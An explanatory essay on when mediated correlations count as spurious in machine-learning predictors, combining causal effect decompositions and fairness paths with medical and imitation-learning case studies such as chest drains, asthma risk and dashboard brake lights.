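### Comparing environments

Differences between environments can sometimes replace an experiment. Suppose A has a variance of 1 in one hospital and 9 in another, and the chain is otherwise the same in both. The slope for predicting B from A is 1 in both hospitals, but the slope for predicting A from B rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A chain explains this with one change, in the variance of A. A fork could produce the same data only if B's variance rose from 2 to 10 and A's dependence on B also changed by exactly the right amount.

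If the graph were a fork and only B's variance rose to 10, the slope for predicting A from B would stay at 0.5, while the slope for predicting B from A would rise from 1 to 1.67. Which slope stays stable is therefore evidence about the direction of the arrow, provided that the environments differ in only a few mechanisms. Two hospitals with different patients, doctors and equipment may not meet this condition.

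*Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) gives a procedure for handling attributes, such as a device on an X-ray, that affect the input but don't cause the target. An attribute can correlate with the target because the target causes it, because the two share a common cause, or because of how the data was selected. In the first case, the attribute is a mediator between the target and the input. Kaur and colleagues want to know which case applies because their training method uses different constraints for each.

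Their procedure has two tests, which use the environment, such as the hospital that took the X-ray:

1. Among cases with the same value of the attribute, is the target independent of the environment? If so, the correlation comes from selection.
2. If not, is the input independent of the environment among cases with the same attribute and the same target? If so, the target causes the attribute. Otherwise, the two are confounded.

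To see why the first test works, suppose that half of all patients have a disease and that a device is equally common among sick and healthy patients. An archive keeps every X-ray of a sick patient with the device or a healthy patient without it, but only one in nine of the others. In the archive, 90% of the X-rays with the device then come from sick patients. This holds whether a hospital uses the device on half of its patients or on a fifth of them, so the target is independent of the hospital once we know whether the device is there.

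Suppose that the disease leads doctors to insert a chest drain. One hospital drains 90% of sick patients and another drains 50%. At both hospitals, 10% of patients without the disease have drains for unrelated reasons. If half the patients at each hospital are sick, 90% of drained patients at the first hospital have the disease, but only 83% at the second, so the first test fails. The second test passes because, if we know that a patient has the disease and a drain, knowing the hospital gives us no further information about the image.

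Confounding makes both tests fail. Suppose old age makes a pacemaker more likely and also makes doctors readier to diagnose a lung disease, whatever the X-ray looks like. Among patients with both a pacemaker and a diagnosis, those from a hospital that rarely gives pacemakers to younger people are more likely to be old. Age is then more likely to account for their diagnosis, and their lungs may look healthier. The hospital therefore still carries information about the image, even when the pacemaker and diagnosis are known.

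These tests work only if researchers observe all the attributes and every attribute that correlates with the target does so for the same type of reason. The environment must also have no link of its own to the features that cause the target. If each hospital has a different scanner and nobody records which, the scanner could make the second test fail, and the procedure would misclassify a mediator as confounded with the target. The hospitals must also differ in a way that affects the attribute. If they all insert drains at the same rates, the first test passes trivially and the procedure wrongly attributes the correlation to selection.

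The third condition fails if, for example, more women visit one hospital than another and sex affects the target. Kaur and colleagues say that in this more general case, observed data can't distinguish the three types and the choice "needs manual input". They think people can often provide it, because knowing how one attribute relates to the target is much easier than knowing the full causal graph. That seems right for chest drains, since doctors know why they insert them. It is less convincing for sex and a diagnosed brain disorder, where an expert may not know how much of the correlation is due to the brain and how much to doctors' habits.

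## When does a mediated correlation count as spurious?

We may know exactly how a correlation arose and still not know whether a predictor should use it. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so the correlation between the two is causal, and anyone who calls it spurious needs a reason other than confounding.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers to find out what researchers mean by "spurious". Only 12 (4%) used a causal definition. Researchers most often called a correlation spurious because it doesn't generalize to new data (44% of papers). The other reasons were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it is harmful (28%) and that a person wouldn't use it (18%). Some papers fall into more than one category.

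### Four criteria and one chest drain

Ye and colleagues explain that, in statistics, a spurious correlation is one that arises by coincidence or from a confounder. By this definition, the drain correlation is not spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes the causal tradition as counting a correlation as spurious if it has no *direct* causal explanation. The drain correlation might then count as spurious, because the drain connects the disease to the image only indirectly. But a more detailed graph can turn any direct cause into an indirect one, so almost any correlation could become spurious under this definition.

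Causality is also a poor guide to whether a correlation is useful. Bell and Wang point out that the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Brightness doesn't affect the tides, but a model that predicts tides from brightness might do fairly well, since nobody is going to change the moon's phase. The correlation in the drain example is causal but much less reliable.

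Its unreliability suggests a different criterion, which is whether the correlation holds across environments. At a hospital that X-rays patients before treating them, drains don't help identify who has a newly collapsed lung, so the correlation counts as spurious if the model will be used there. This criterion requires specifying the settings in which a correlation should hold, because no correlation holds in every conceivable setting and all of them would otherwise be spurious. Even the way a collapsed lung looks on an X-ray depends on the scanner. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely specify these settings.

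Another option is to ask what the task requires, as Steinmann and colleagues do. The drain is useless at best for finding collapsed lungs that need treatment, but it is good evidence for counting how many patients in an archive had a collapsed lung. The label is "collapsed lung" in both cases, so the label alone doesn't define the task. Bell and Wang illustrate this with a photograph of an angler holding a fish, from the image collection ImageNet. The photograph is labeled "tench", a kind of fish, and the angler counts as irrelevant because "angler" isn't among the available labels.

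The remaining criterion is unfairness. Suppose a model flags 90% of collapsed lungs when the X-ray shows a drain and 50% when it doesn't. If 90% of insured patients with a collapsed lung have a drain by the time of the X-ray, but only 50% of uninsured ones do, the model finds 86% of the cases among the insured and 70% among the uninsured. It therefore misses more cases in the group that doctors are slower to treat. If doctors treated both groups equally slowly, this objection would disappear, but the model would still miss half of untreated patients.

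A correlation can also be stable but unfair. Bell and Wang give the example of software that detects toxic comments. A lot of online abuse targets minority groups, so mentions of those groups predict toxicity and will probably continue to. A model that relies on them will flag many innocent comments.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Some features are undesirable only when a model relies on them alone. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares two kinds of feature in text. Reviews that mention *Titanic* may be mostly positive because search engines return positive reviews of famous films, but replacing the title wouldn't change a reviewer's opinion. The word "not" also correlates with negative reviews, but removing it often changes the meaning, so even a perfect reader has to use it.

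They make this precise with two probabilities. Write Y(X_i = x) for the label that a text would have if somebody set feature X_i to x. With the rest of the text held fixed, and then averaged over texts:

- Probability of necessity: PN = P(Y(X_i ≠ x) ≠ y | X_i = x, Y = y)
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y(X_i = x) = y | X_i ≠ x, Y ≠ y)

Suppose that replacing "not" changes the label of 80% of the negative reviews that contain it (PN = 0.8), and that adding "not" turns 30% of the non-negative reviews without it negative (PS = 0.3). Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, which is 0.7 here, so "not" is spurious but necessary. *Titanic* has a PN and a PS of about zero, which makes it both spurious and irrelevant. They admit that the definition may be too strict, because context can alter the effect of almost any feature.

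The two kinds of feature need different tests. We can check whether film titles affect a model's predictions by swapping them, but replacing "not" *should* change the prediction, so researchers instead look for examples that share the feature but have different labels. These examples usually differ in other ways too. Models trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another often predict that it does when the two share most of their words. Joshi and colleagues tested the language model RoBERTa-large on pairs where this prediction is wrong. It got 93.6% right when the pairs came from the same dataset as its training data, but 56.2% on a purpose-built set, which also contained unfamiliar grammar. Such a test can therefore make reliance on a necessary feature look worse than it is.

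A single word can also correlate with a label for both reasons. "Not" can make one sentence contradict another, but the people who wrote the training examples also tended to add it when asked for a contradiction. This made the correlation stronger than the language alone would have made it.

These probabilities assume that the features cause the label, and they don't distinguish the chest drain from the visible edge of the collapsed lung, which is what the designers want the model to use. Adding either one to a healthy patient's X-ray doesn't collapse the lung, and erasing either one doesn't cure a collapsed lung, so both have a PN and a PS of zero. (If the label is a radiologist's reading of the image, the features do cause it.) When the target causes the input, we need to compare the paths that lead from the target to the prediction.

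### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the standard definitions, building on earlier work by Robins and Greenland. Take the chain A → B → C and add an arrow from A straight to C. Let B(a) be the value that B would have if somebody set A to a, and let C(a, b) be the value that C would have if somebody set both. C(a) is short for C(a, B(a)). When A changes from a₀ to a₁, its average effects on C are:

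- Total effect: TE = E[C(a₁)] − E[C(a₀)]
- Controlled direct effect: CDE(b) = E[C(a₁, b)] − E[C(a₀, b)]
- Natural direct effect: NDE = E[C(a₁, B(a₀))] − E[C(a₀)]
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[C(a₀, B(a₁))] − E[C(a₀)]

The controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at one value for everybody. The natural direct effect changes A but keeps each person's mediator at the value it would have had without that change. The natural indirect effect changes only the mediator, to the value it would have had if A had changed.

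Let A be a collapsed lung, B a drain and C a flag from the model. The model flags these shares of images:

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 90% | 50% |
| No collapsed lung | 70% | 10% |

As at one of the hospitals in the previous section, 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it have drains. The model then flags 86% of patients with the disease and 16% of those without it, a total effect of 70 percentage points.

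The controlled direct effect is 20 points if everybody has a drain and 40 if nobody does. If no hidden common causes are at work, we can get the natural direct effect by weighting these two figures by how common drains are without the disease:

NDE = Σ_b [E(C | a₁, b) − E(C | a₀, b)] × P(b | a₀) = 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 40 = 38 points.

For the natural indirect effect, we keep the lungs healthy and raise the share of patients with drains from 10% to 90%:

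NIE = Σ_b E(C | a₀, b) × [P(b | a₁) − P(b | a₀)] = 0.8 × 60 = 48 points.

These add up to 86 points, but the total effect is 70, because a drain raises the flag rate by 60 points when the lung is healthy and by only 40 when it has collapsed. Pearl shows that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect *of the reverse change*. If we start with collapsed lungs and cut the share of drains from 90% to 10%, the flag rate changes by −0.8 × 40 = −32 points, and 38 − (−32) = 70. In a linear model, the reverse change has the opposite effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

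(Calculating natural effects from data also requires the untestable assumptions that Steen and Vansteelandt discuss.)

A path-specific effect follows only some of the routes. A drain shows up on an X-ray as a tube, but it also helps the lung to re-expand, which changes the lung's appearance, L. To isolate the route through the visible tube, we let the tube respond to the disease and keep the lung as it would be without the disease. If the flag now depends on the drain and the lung's appearance, C(b, l), the effect is

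E[C(B(a₁), L(a₀, B(a₀)))] − E[C(B(a₀), L(a₀, B(a₀)))].

In general, we pass the new value along the arrows we have selected and the old value along all the others. Here we must use the new value of a patient's drain for the tube and the old value for the lung. Pearl notes that data can't always determine an effect like this, even when the variables have no hidden common causes.

Pearl also gives a reason to be warier of mediated effects than of direct ones. A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancies, which can cause thrombosis too. The direct effect is biological and should be similar everywhere, but the indirect effect depends on how many of the women would otherwise become pregnant, which varies between populations. This rule of thumb is useful but has many exceptions. For example, a new scanner could change how collapsed lungs look on scans while doctors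 keep inserting drains as before.

### Dividing up what a predictor has learned

*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026) applies this reasoning to predictors whose input is an effect of the target. It starts from P(ŷ | y₁) − P(ŷ | y₀), which in our example is the share of collapsed lungs that the model flags minus the share of uncollapsed lungs that it flags. Part of this difference may come from shortcuts, so a bigger difference doesn't necessarily mean a better model.

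They adapt a formula from Plecko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*. According to *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), Zhang and Bareinboim first derived the split in 2018. Let W be the mediators, and let ŷ(y₁, W(y₀)) be the prediction if somebody set the target to y₁ but left the mediators as they would be under y₀. Then

P(ŷ | y₁) − P(ŷ | y₀) = stable − indirect − spurious, where

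- stable = P(ŷ(y₁, W(y₀)) | y₀) − P(ŷ(y₀) | y₀)
- indirect = P(ŷ(y₁, W(y₀)) | y₀) − P(ŷ(y₁) | y₀)
- spurious = P(ŷ(y₁) | y₀) − P(ŷ(y₁) | y₁)

The indirect and spurious parts have minus signs because they describe the reverse change, as in Pearl's theorem. If we substitute the three definitions, everything cancels except the two terms on the left.

To give the spurious part something to measure, we need a confounder. Suppose that smoking makes a collapsed lung more likely and leaves its own marks on the X-ray. Of the patients with a collapsed lung, 60% smoke, compared with 20% of the others. Let the earlier flag rates apply to non-smokers, and add 10 points to each for smokers. We can now go from healthy patients to sick ones in three steps:

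| Patients | Flagged | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| No collapsed lung | 18% | |
| The same patients if their lungs collapsed but their drains stayed as they were | 56% | 38 (stable) |
| The same patients if doctors also treated them as usual | 88% | 32 (indirect) |
| Patients who really have a collapsed lung | 92% | 4 (spurious) |

The drain accounts for 32 of the 74 points and the confounder for 4. Correcting only for confounding would remove the 4 points and leave a model that still depends heavily on drains.

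In this vocabulary only the 4 points are "spurious", which matches the statistical definition. But Kavak and colleagues also treat the indirect part as bias, and prove that, under certain assumptions, one condition on the predictions removes both parts. They assume that the part they treat as stable is in fact stable. The formula separates the paths but doesn't show which of them will change.

### Mediators worth keeping

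Not every mediator should be treated as a bias. A collapsed lung can trap enough air in the chest to push the windpipe to one side, which shows on the X-ray. Like the drain, the displaced windpipe is a mediator between the disease and the image, but it depends on anatomy rather than hospital policy. In a sufficiently detailed graph, every path from the disease to the image runs through a mediator, so a model that ignored all mediators would have nothing left to use.

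Kavak and colleagues allow for this with what they call selective mediation. They divide the mediators into stable and unstable ones, and discourage the model from depending on the unstable ones or on the confounders. People have to decide which mediators are stable, and they may disagree. In one experiment Kavak and colleagues treat negation words as a bias, whereas Joshi and colleagues consider them necessary. These positions are compatible because the method penalizes only dependence that the true label doesn't account for.

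Fairness researchers had already faced a similar choice, because a person's sex or race can affect a decision along several paths. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Suppose one department admits 60% of applicants and another 20%, regardless of sex. If 70% of men but only 30% of women apply to the less selective department, the university admits 48% of men and 32% of women. Sex has no direct effect on admission in this example, and the whole gap comes from the choice of department.

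*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) calls department choice a resolving variable, meaning that sex influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. The paper describes two possible defaults. A skeptic objects to every path from sex to the decision unless a resolving variable blocks it. A benevolent observer accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name, that should not affect the decision. Kavak and colleagues are skeptics, since they treat a mediator as a bias until somebody makes an exception for it.

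Blocking an unacceptable path can require giving the predictor more information. Suppose referees score applicants with foreign-sounding names 5 points lower than they deserve. Hiding the names from the predictor leaves the penalty in the scores. A predictor that sees the names can add the 5 points back, and changing a name would then no longer change the prediction. This would meet Kilbertus and colleagues' condition for avoiding proxy discrimination, which is that P(Ŷ | do(name = n)) must be the same for every name n.

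In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) extend this kind of correction to individual paths. They define a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person's sex been different *along the unfair paths only*. If sex affects both the department a woman chooses and the score that a biased interviewer gives her, their method corrects the score and leaves the department unchanged. It keeps the score's information about her ability, which earlier methods discarded by averaging over the score or cancelling it out. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out that if every path is unfair, this definition becomes the stricter one known as counterfactual fairness.

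The same choice arises for confounders. Plecko and Bareinboim consider cases where business necessity, a legal justification for some unequal outcomes, applies to one confounder but not another, so they split the spurious part further. A confounded path can therefore be acceptable when a mediated one isn't, and knowing which kind of path we have doesn't settle whether a predictor may use it.

The data don't settle this question either. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even after someone has specified the resolving variables, no criterion based only on the observed distribution can always determine whether the best predictor discriminates along paths that don't pass through those variables.

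### Does this make spuriousness a matter of purpose?

One objection is that "spurious" now describes what developers want rather than anything about the correlation. Bell and Wang accept this, writing that spuriousness "is in the eye of the beholder". If they are right, two people could agree on every fact about the drain and still disagree about whether it is a shortcut.

Two people could disagree about whether a mediated correlation is spurious, but only if they had different uses for the predictor in mind. The intended use determines where and when people will rely on the predictor, and therefore which mechanisms may differ from those in the training data. Whether the predictor's error rises when those mechanisms change is a question of fact.

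We can check this for the model that uses drains. Suppose half the images show a collapsed lung, and compare this model with one that ignores drains and is right 80% of the time in both settings. In an archive from the original hospital, the model that uses drains flags 92% of collapsed lungs and 18% of other images. It is therefore right 87% of the time, and we should prefer it. In an emergency department, where nobody has a drain yet, it flags 56% of collapsed lungs and 12% of other images, so it is right only 72% of the time and we should prefer the other model. Once we know where a model will be used, we can say which is better, and a developer who wanted the use of drains to be harmless in the emergency department would be wrong.

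The reply depends on people predicting which mechanisms will change, and they may get this wrong. It also doesn't help with fairness, because an unfair path can be stable. Bell and Wang give the example of an image generator that mostly draws men when asked for a CEO. Most CEOs of large American companies are men, so the pictures match the facts, and tests of accuracy in new environments may never reveal a problem. People have to decide on moral grounds whether the generator should reproduce that pattern, which *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) calls a deliberate judgment call.

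## Where have mediated shortcuts led predictors astray?

The asthma and chest-drain examples used invented numbers, but both come from real medical predictors. In these and several other cases, a predictor did well on held-out data partly because the data reflected how a doctor or driver had already responded to the situation.

### Asthma and intensive care

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one of the project's datasets, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who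 died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Another method in the project was less accurate but learned rules that people could read. One rule linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death. This surprised the researchers, but the pattern in the records was real, because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care.

The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and the researchers decided not to use it on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as leaving asthma out of the data, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have recommended against admitting them. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers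 risk, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the old datasets, which has 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. Their model adds up a separate risk curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features, so people can inspect and edit every part. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which is much harder to inspect. The model learned the same association between asthma and a lower risk of death. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care.

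In the causal graph, asthma improves survival by leading to intensive care, but also reduces it directly. None of the 46 features records what care the patients received, so the model could not separate the two effects. Testing it on held-out patients didn't reveal the problem, because doctors had treated those patients in the same way. The correlation between asthma and survival would no longer hold if the hospital stopped giving asthmatics priority, which it might do if it trusted the model.

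This graph is an interpretation based on what doctors said about their own practice. Caruana and colleagues point out that randomizing patients' care to check such things is usually unethical. An abstract for a talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, gives a more tentative account, in which the doctors thought asthmatics "probably" went straight to the hospital and possibly to intensive care. It adds that asthmatics probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner, which would be another mediator.

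The two mediators, early arrival and priority for intensive care, would respond to different interventions. A new admissions policy could end the priority for intensive care, but asthmatics would still arrive early. If they also come in with mild cases that other people would manage at home, part of the pattern comes from selection. Treatment probably explains a good deal of the apparent benefit of asthma, but we don't know how much.

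### Signs that a doctor has already acted

In the pneumonia data, the doctors' response changed the target, whereas treating a collapsed lung with a chest drain changes the input, because the drain is visible on the X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined an existing neural network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain.

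The radiologist then recorded which test images showed a drain. The network's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Its positive predictions were right 90% of the time when there was a drain and 60% when there wasn't. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients whose doctors had already found the problem. These patients need the network least, because a collapsed lung is usually harmless once treated but can be fatal if not.

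(The three AUCs don't quite fit together. If both groups of cases were compared with the same images of other patients, the overall figure should be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. The comparison groups may have differed.)

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the drain a "non-causal" feature because it doesn't cause the disease. But they also describe it as the usual treatment, which fits the graph disease → drain → image.

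It is less certain how much of the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 comes from the network's use of the drain. Doctors often leave a small collapse to heal by itself, and small collapses are harder to see, so a network that ignored drains might also do worse on patients without them. But a drain helps the lung re-expand, which should make treated cases harder to see.

Images of patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung provide a better test. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) trained classifiers on CXR14 and another public dataset, CheXpert, and found that they were consistently more confident of a collapsed lung when the image showed a drain. This was true for men and women, and for images with and without a collapsed lung, although the evidence for images without one comes only from CheXpert because CXR14 had no drain labels for them. Patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung may differ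 in other ways, such as having only just recovered, but the result makes it hard to believe that the classifiers ignored the drains.

The 0.77 is a rough estimate of how well this network would do in an emergency department, where the correlation disappears because nobody has a drain yet. It could be too low, since the untreated patients there include people with large collapses who will soon get a drain, while CXR14's patients without drains probably include many whose doctors decided they didn't need one.

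Treated patients still complicate the evaluation of models newer than the network in the 2019 study. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests models that take both images and text, and warns that some of CXR14's positive labels belong to images taken after treatment. The study therefore repeats its main result on a dataset in which a radiologist outlined every collapsed lung. The outlines confirm that the disease is visible in those images, but a drain can still appear next to it.

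Drug records can reveal a diagnosis in the same way. In their 2023 work on leakage, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discuss models that "predict" high blood pressure from data that include blood-pressure drugs. Leakage means that a model's training and test data contain information they shouldn't, often because it won't be available when the model is used. The causal graph is high blood pressure → prescription → record.

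Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people have high blood pressure, and only 200 of those 300 take drugs for it. A rule that predicts high blood pressure from drug use alone is correct for 900 people, or 90%. But a clinic that wants to find new cases will use the rule on the 800 people who take no drugs. The rule misses all 100 cases in this group, yet is still correct for about 88% of the group because the other 700 people don't have high blood pressure. The correlation between drug use and high blood pressure would also weaken if doctors followed a new guideline to try diet and exercise before drugs.

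### Ink around suspicious moles

Surgeons sometimes mark a mole with violet ink before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how this ink affects a neural network, approved as a medical device in Europe, that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They used three sets of images, each showing 130 moles or melanomas.

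Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reports that ink markings on skin raised the network's melanoma scores, and that the network misclassified significantly more harmless moles as melanomas. Winkler and colleagues suggest that many of the melanomas in the training images may have had ink around them, and recommend keeping ink out of images meant for such networks.

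If doctors had marked those melanomas because they looked dangerous, the graph would be melanoma → suspicious appearance → ink → image. The ink would be a mediator, though it would reflect a doctor's suspicion rather than a confirmed diagnosis. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a similar "theoretical risk" for its own network, that doctors might mark the more suspicious lesions. The risk was probably smaller in that study because all the lesions were melanomas that needed surgery.

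The mediated graph for the ink is only one interpretation. Another possibility is that specialist clinics see more melanomas and also mark every lesion before photographing it. The clinic would then be a confounder, and the ink would carry information about the clinic but not about any particular mole.

We could separate these explanations by checking whether ink predicts melanoma within a single clinic. It should if doctors mark the moles that worry them, but not if the clinic marks every mole. In either case, the network would become less accurate if a clinic also began to mark harmless moles, for example to track them between visits.

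### The hour of a blood test

The times at which doctors order tests also reflect their suspicions. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated in a year between 2005 and 2006, except those over 89 or with missing age or sex. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they tried to predict whether a patient would be alive three years after the end of that year.

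They compared the information in each test's result with the information in its timing, which included the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's last test of the same kind. All of their models also used the patient's age, sex and race. Timing or results improved the predictions for 174 of the tests, and timing was more useful than the result for 118 of these (68%).

Even without its result, a test order helped predict survival. For 233 of the 272 tests, patients who had the test were significantly more or less likely to die than similar patients who didn't. Most tests were associated with lower survival, but 22 were associated with higher survival, including cholesterol tests that the hospitals typically ordered at routine checkups.

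The white blood cell count, which can indicate an infection, shows how strong the effect of timing can be. These are the survival rates that Agniel and colleagues report:

| When the doctor ordered the test | Normal result | Low result | High result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any time | 94.3% | 86.7% | 87.9% |
| 4 a.m. | 85.4% | | |
| 4 p.m. | | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the last one | 78.9% | | |
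| At least a year after the last one | | 97.4% | 95.3% |

A patient with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. was less likely to survive than one with an abnormal count at 4 p.m. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. The hour itself does no harm, so delaying a test would not improve a patient's chances.

Their explanation implies the graph illness → doctor's concern → time of test → record, in which the doctor's concern and the time of the test are mediators. But the target here is survival, which is a later effect of the illness. Illness is therefore a common cause of the test's timing and the patient's survival, which makes it a confounder in the strict sense. If the target were whether the patient is ill now, the same hospital routine would produce a mediated correlation, as with the chest drain.

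A change in that routine would break either correlation. If a hospital started testing every patient at 4 a.m., the hour would no longer help identify the sick ones. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model using such information might be useful only at the hospitals that supplied its data, and that developers should update it as practices there change.

They are also cautious about the graph. Inpatients have more of the early-morning tests, but this explains only part of the relationship between the hour and survival. Some test results vary naturally over the day, so the hour may also carry biological information. Because they deliberately used very simple models, the comparison doesn't show how much timing would add to a good prediction of survival.

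Agniel and colleagues don't think developers should simply discard the timing of tests. A doctor's decision to order a test at 4 a.m. reflects their experience and examination of the patient, much of which appears nowhere else in the record. Keeping the timing seems right for a model that will stay in the same hospital and get regular updates, but it is a worse idea for a model meant to detect illness before a doctor does.

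The pneumonia model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* similarly predicted a lower risk for patients with a zero recorded for a common kidney test. A zero meant that nobody had measured it or that the result was assumed to be normal. Caruana and colleagues think doctors typically don't order the test for patients who look healthy.

The Boston records are twenty years old, but newer models have the same problem. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that makes predictions from cancer patients' blood tests over time. Doctors rarely order all 39 measurements at once, so a separate model first fills in the missing ones. The predictor can still partly detect which measurements doctors ordered, and the study includes control analyses of how much this contributes to its predictions.

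### The brake light

Outside medicine, the best-known case comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying recordings of an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a program that learns to drive from pictures of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, so the program can copy the driver very accurately by braking whenever the light is on. But when the program drives by itself, the light won't come on until it brakes, so it doesn't stop for a pedestrian. The same program drives well if its training pictures don't show the dashboard.

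Tests on recordings don't reveal the problem. Suppose the driver brakes for 10 frames in a row out of every 100, and the light in each frame shows what the driver did in the frame before. A program that brakes whenever the light is on would be 98% accurate, because it would be wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. But it would never start to brake on its own. A program that watches the road and makes mistakes in 3% of frames would score slightly lower on the recordings but be far safer.

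De Haan and colleagues tested the idea behind the brake light illustration on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave some programs an extra input, the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. All the programs predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings they hadn't trained on. But when they had to act for themselves, the ones with the extra input needed many more training recordings to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, they played worse than the others even though they predicted the expert's moves better.

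De Haan and colleagues also point to an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in the realistic driving game GTA-V, which compared a program that was given the car's recent positions with one that wasn't. The program with this history predicted the recorded driving better, but it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The number of collisions varied a lot, so the size of that difference is uncertain. Attributing the worse driving to a shortcut is an interpretation, because the history also contains useful information for driving and the experiment did not isolate the effect of copying past actions.

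Researchers disagree about how to draw the causal graph for the brake light. De Haan and colleagues say that the light is an effect of braking, which suggests the graph braking → light → image, where the light mediates between the target and the input. But in their formal graph, the program predicts the driver's *next* action from the current image. The previous action and situation affect everything in that image, including the light, and de Haan and colleagues call the two together a confounder.

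Two more recent papers, *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), treat the road hazard, which is outside the car, as a hidden confounder that causes both the braking and the light.

These readings are compatible if we separate earlier braking from later braking. A pedestrian makes the driver brake, which turns on the light, and also makes the driver keep braking a moment later. The graph is light ← earlier braking ← pedestrian → later braking. The pedestrian confounds the light and the later braking, and the earlier braking mediates the pedestrian's effect on the light. If we ignore the delay and treat the braking as a single action, only the chain braking → light → image is left.

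Under all of these graphs, switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake, because the driver never used the light to decide. De Haan and colleagues mention this intervention as a way to show that the light isn't a cause of the expert's behavior.

They turn the idea into a method for finding which inputs the expert uses. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, so they train a single network that can act on any of these sets. They then either test different sets in the environment to see which gives the best results, or ask the expert what to do in the situations where the network's action depends most on which set it uses. Both options require more than recordings, and testing a bad set on a real road could be dangerous.

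### A confounded case for comparison

Some shortcuts in hospital data are not mediated. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions models meant to detect pneumonia that instead relied on signs of which hospital had taken the X-ray, a finding usually credited to Zech and colleagues in 2018. Hospitals use different scanners and print different markings on their images, and some see far more pneumonia than others.

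Suppose a dataset contains 100 X-rays from each of two hospitals, with 40 cases of pneumonia at one and 5 at the other. A model that recognizes only the hospital can rank every X-ray from the first hospital above every X-ray from the second. Its AUC is 0.75 on the whole dataset but 0.5 within each hospital, which is no better than guessing.

The natural graph here is image ← hospital → diagnosis, which makes the hospital a confounder. It affects how the image looks and, through the patients it admits or the habits of its doctors, how often pneumonia appears in the records. Intervening on the disease shows how this case differs from the chest drain. If a healthy patient's lung collapsed, doctors would soon insert a drain, but if a healthy patient caught pneumonia, the markings that the hospital prints on its X-rays would stay the same.

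Recent research on medical shortcuts often starts from a graph like this one. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) uses a graph in which a common cause affects the disease and another variable, and both of these affect the image. In one of the paper's tests, the disease is fluid around the lungs and the other variable is the patient's sex. The paper also lists "hospital-specific workflows" among the sources of shortcuts. A workflow fits the graph if each hospital applies it to everyone, but a workflow that responds to the disease, such as draining collapsed lungs, requires an arrow from the disease to the other variable.

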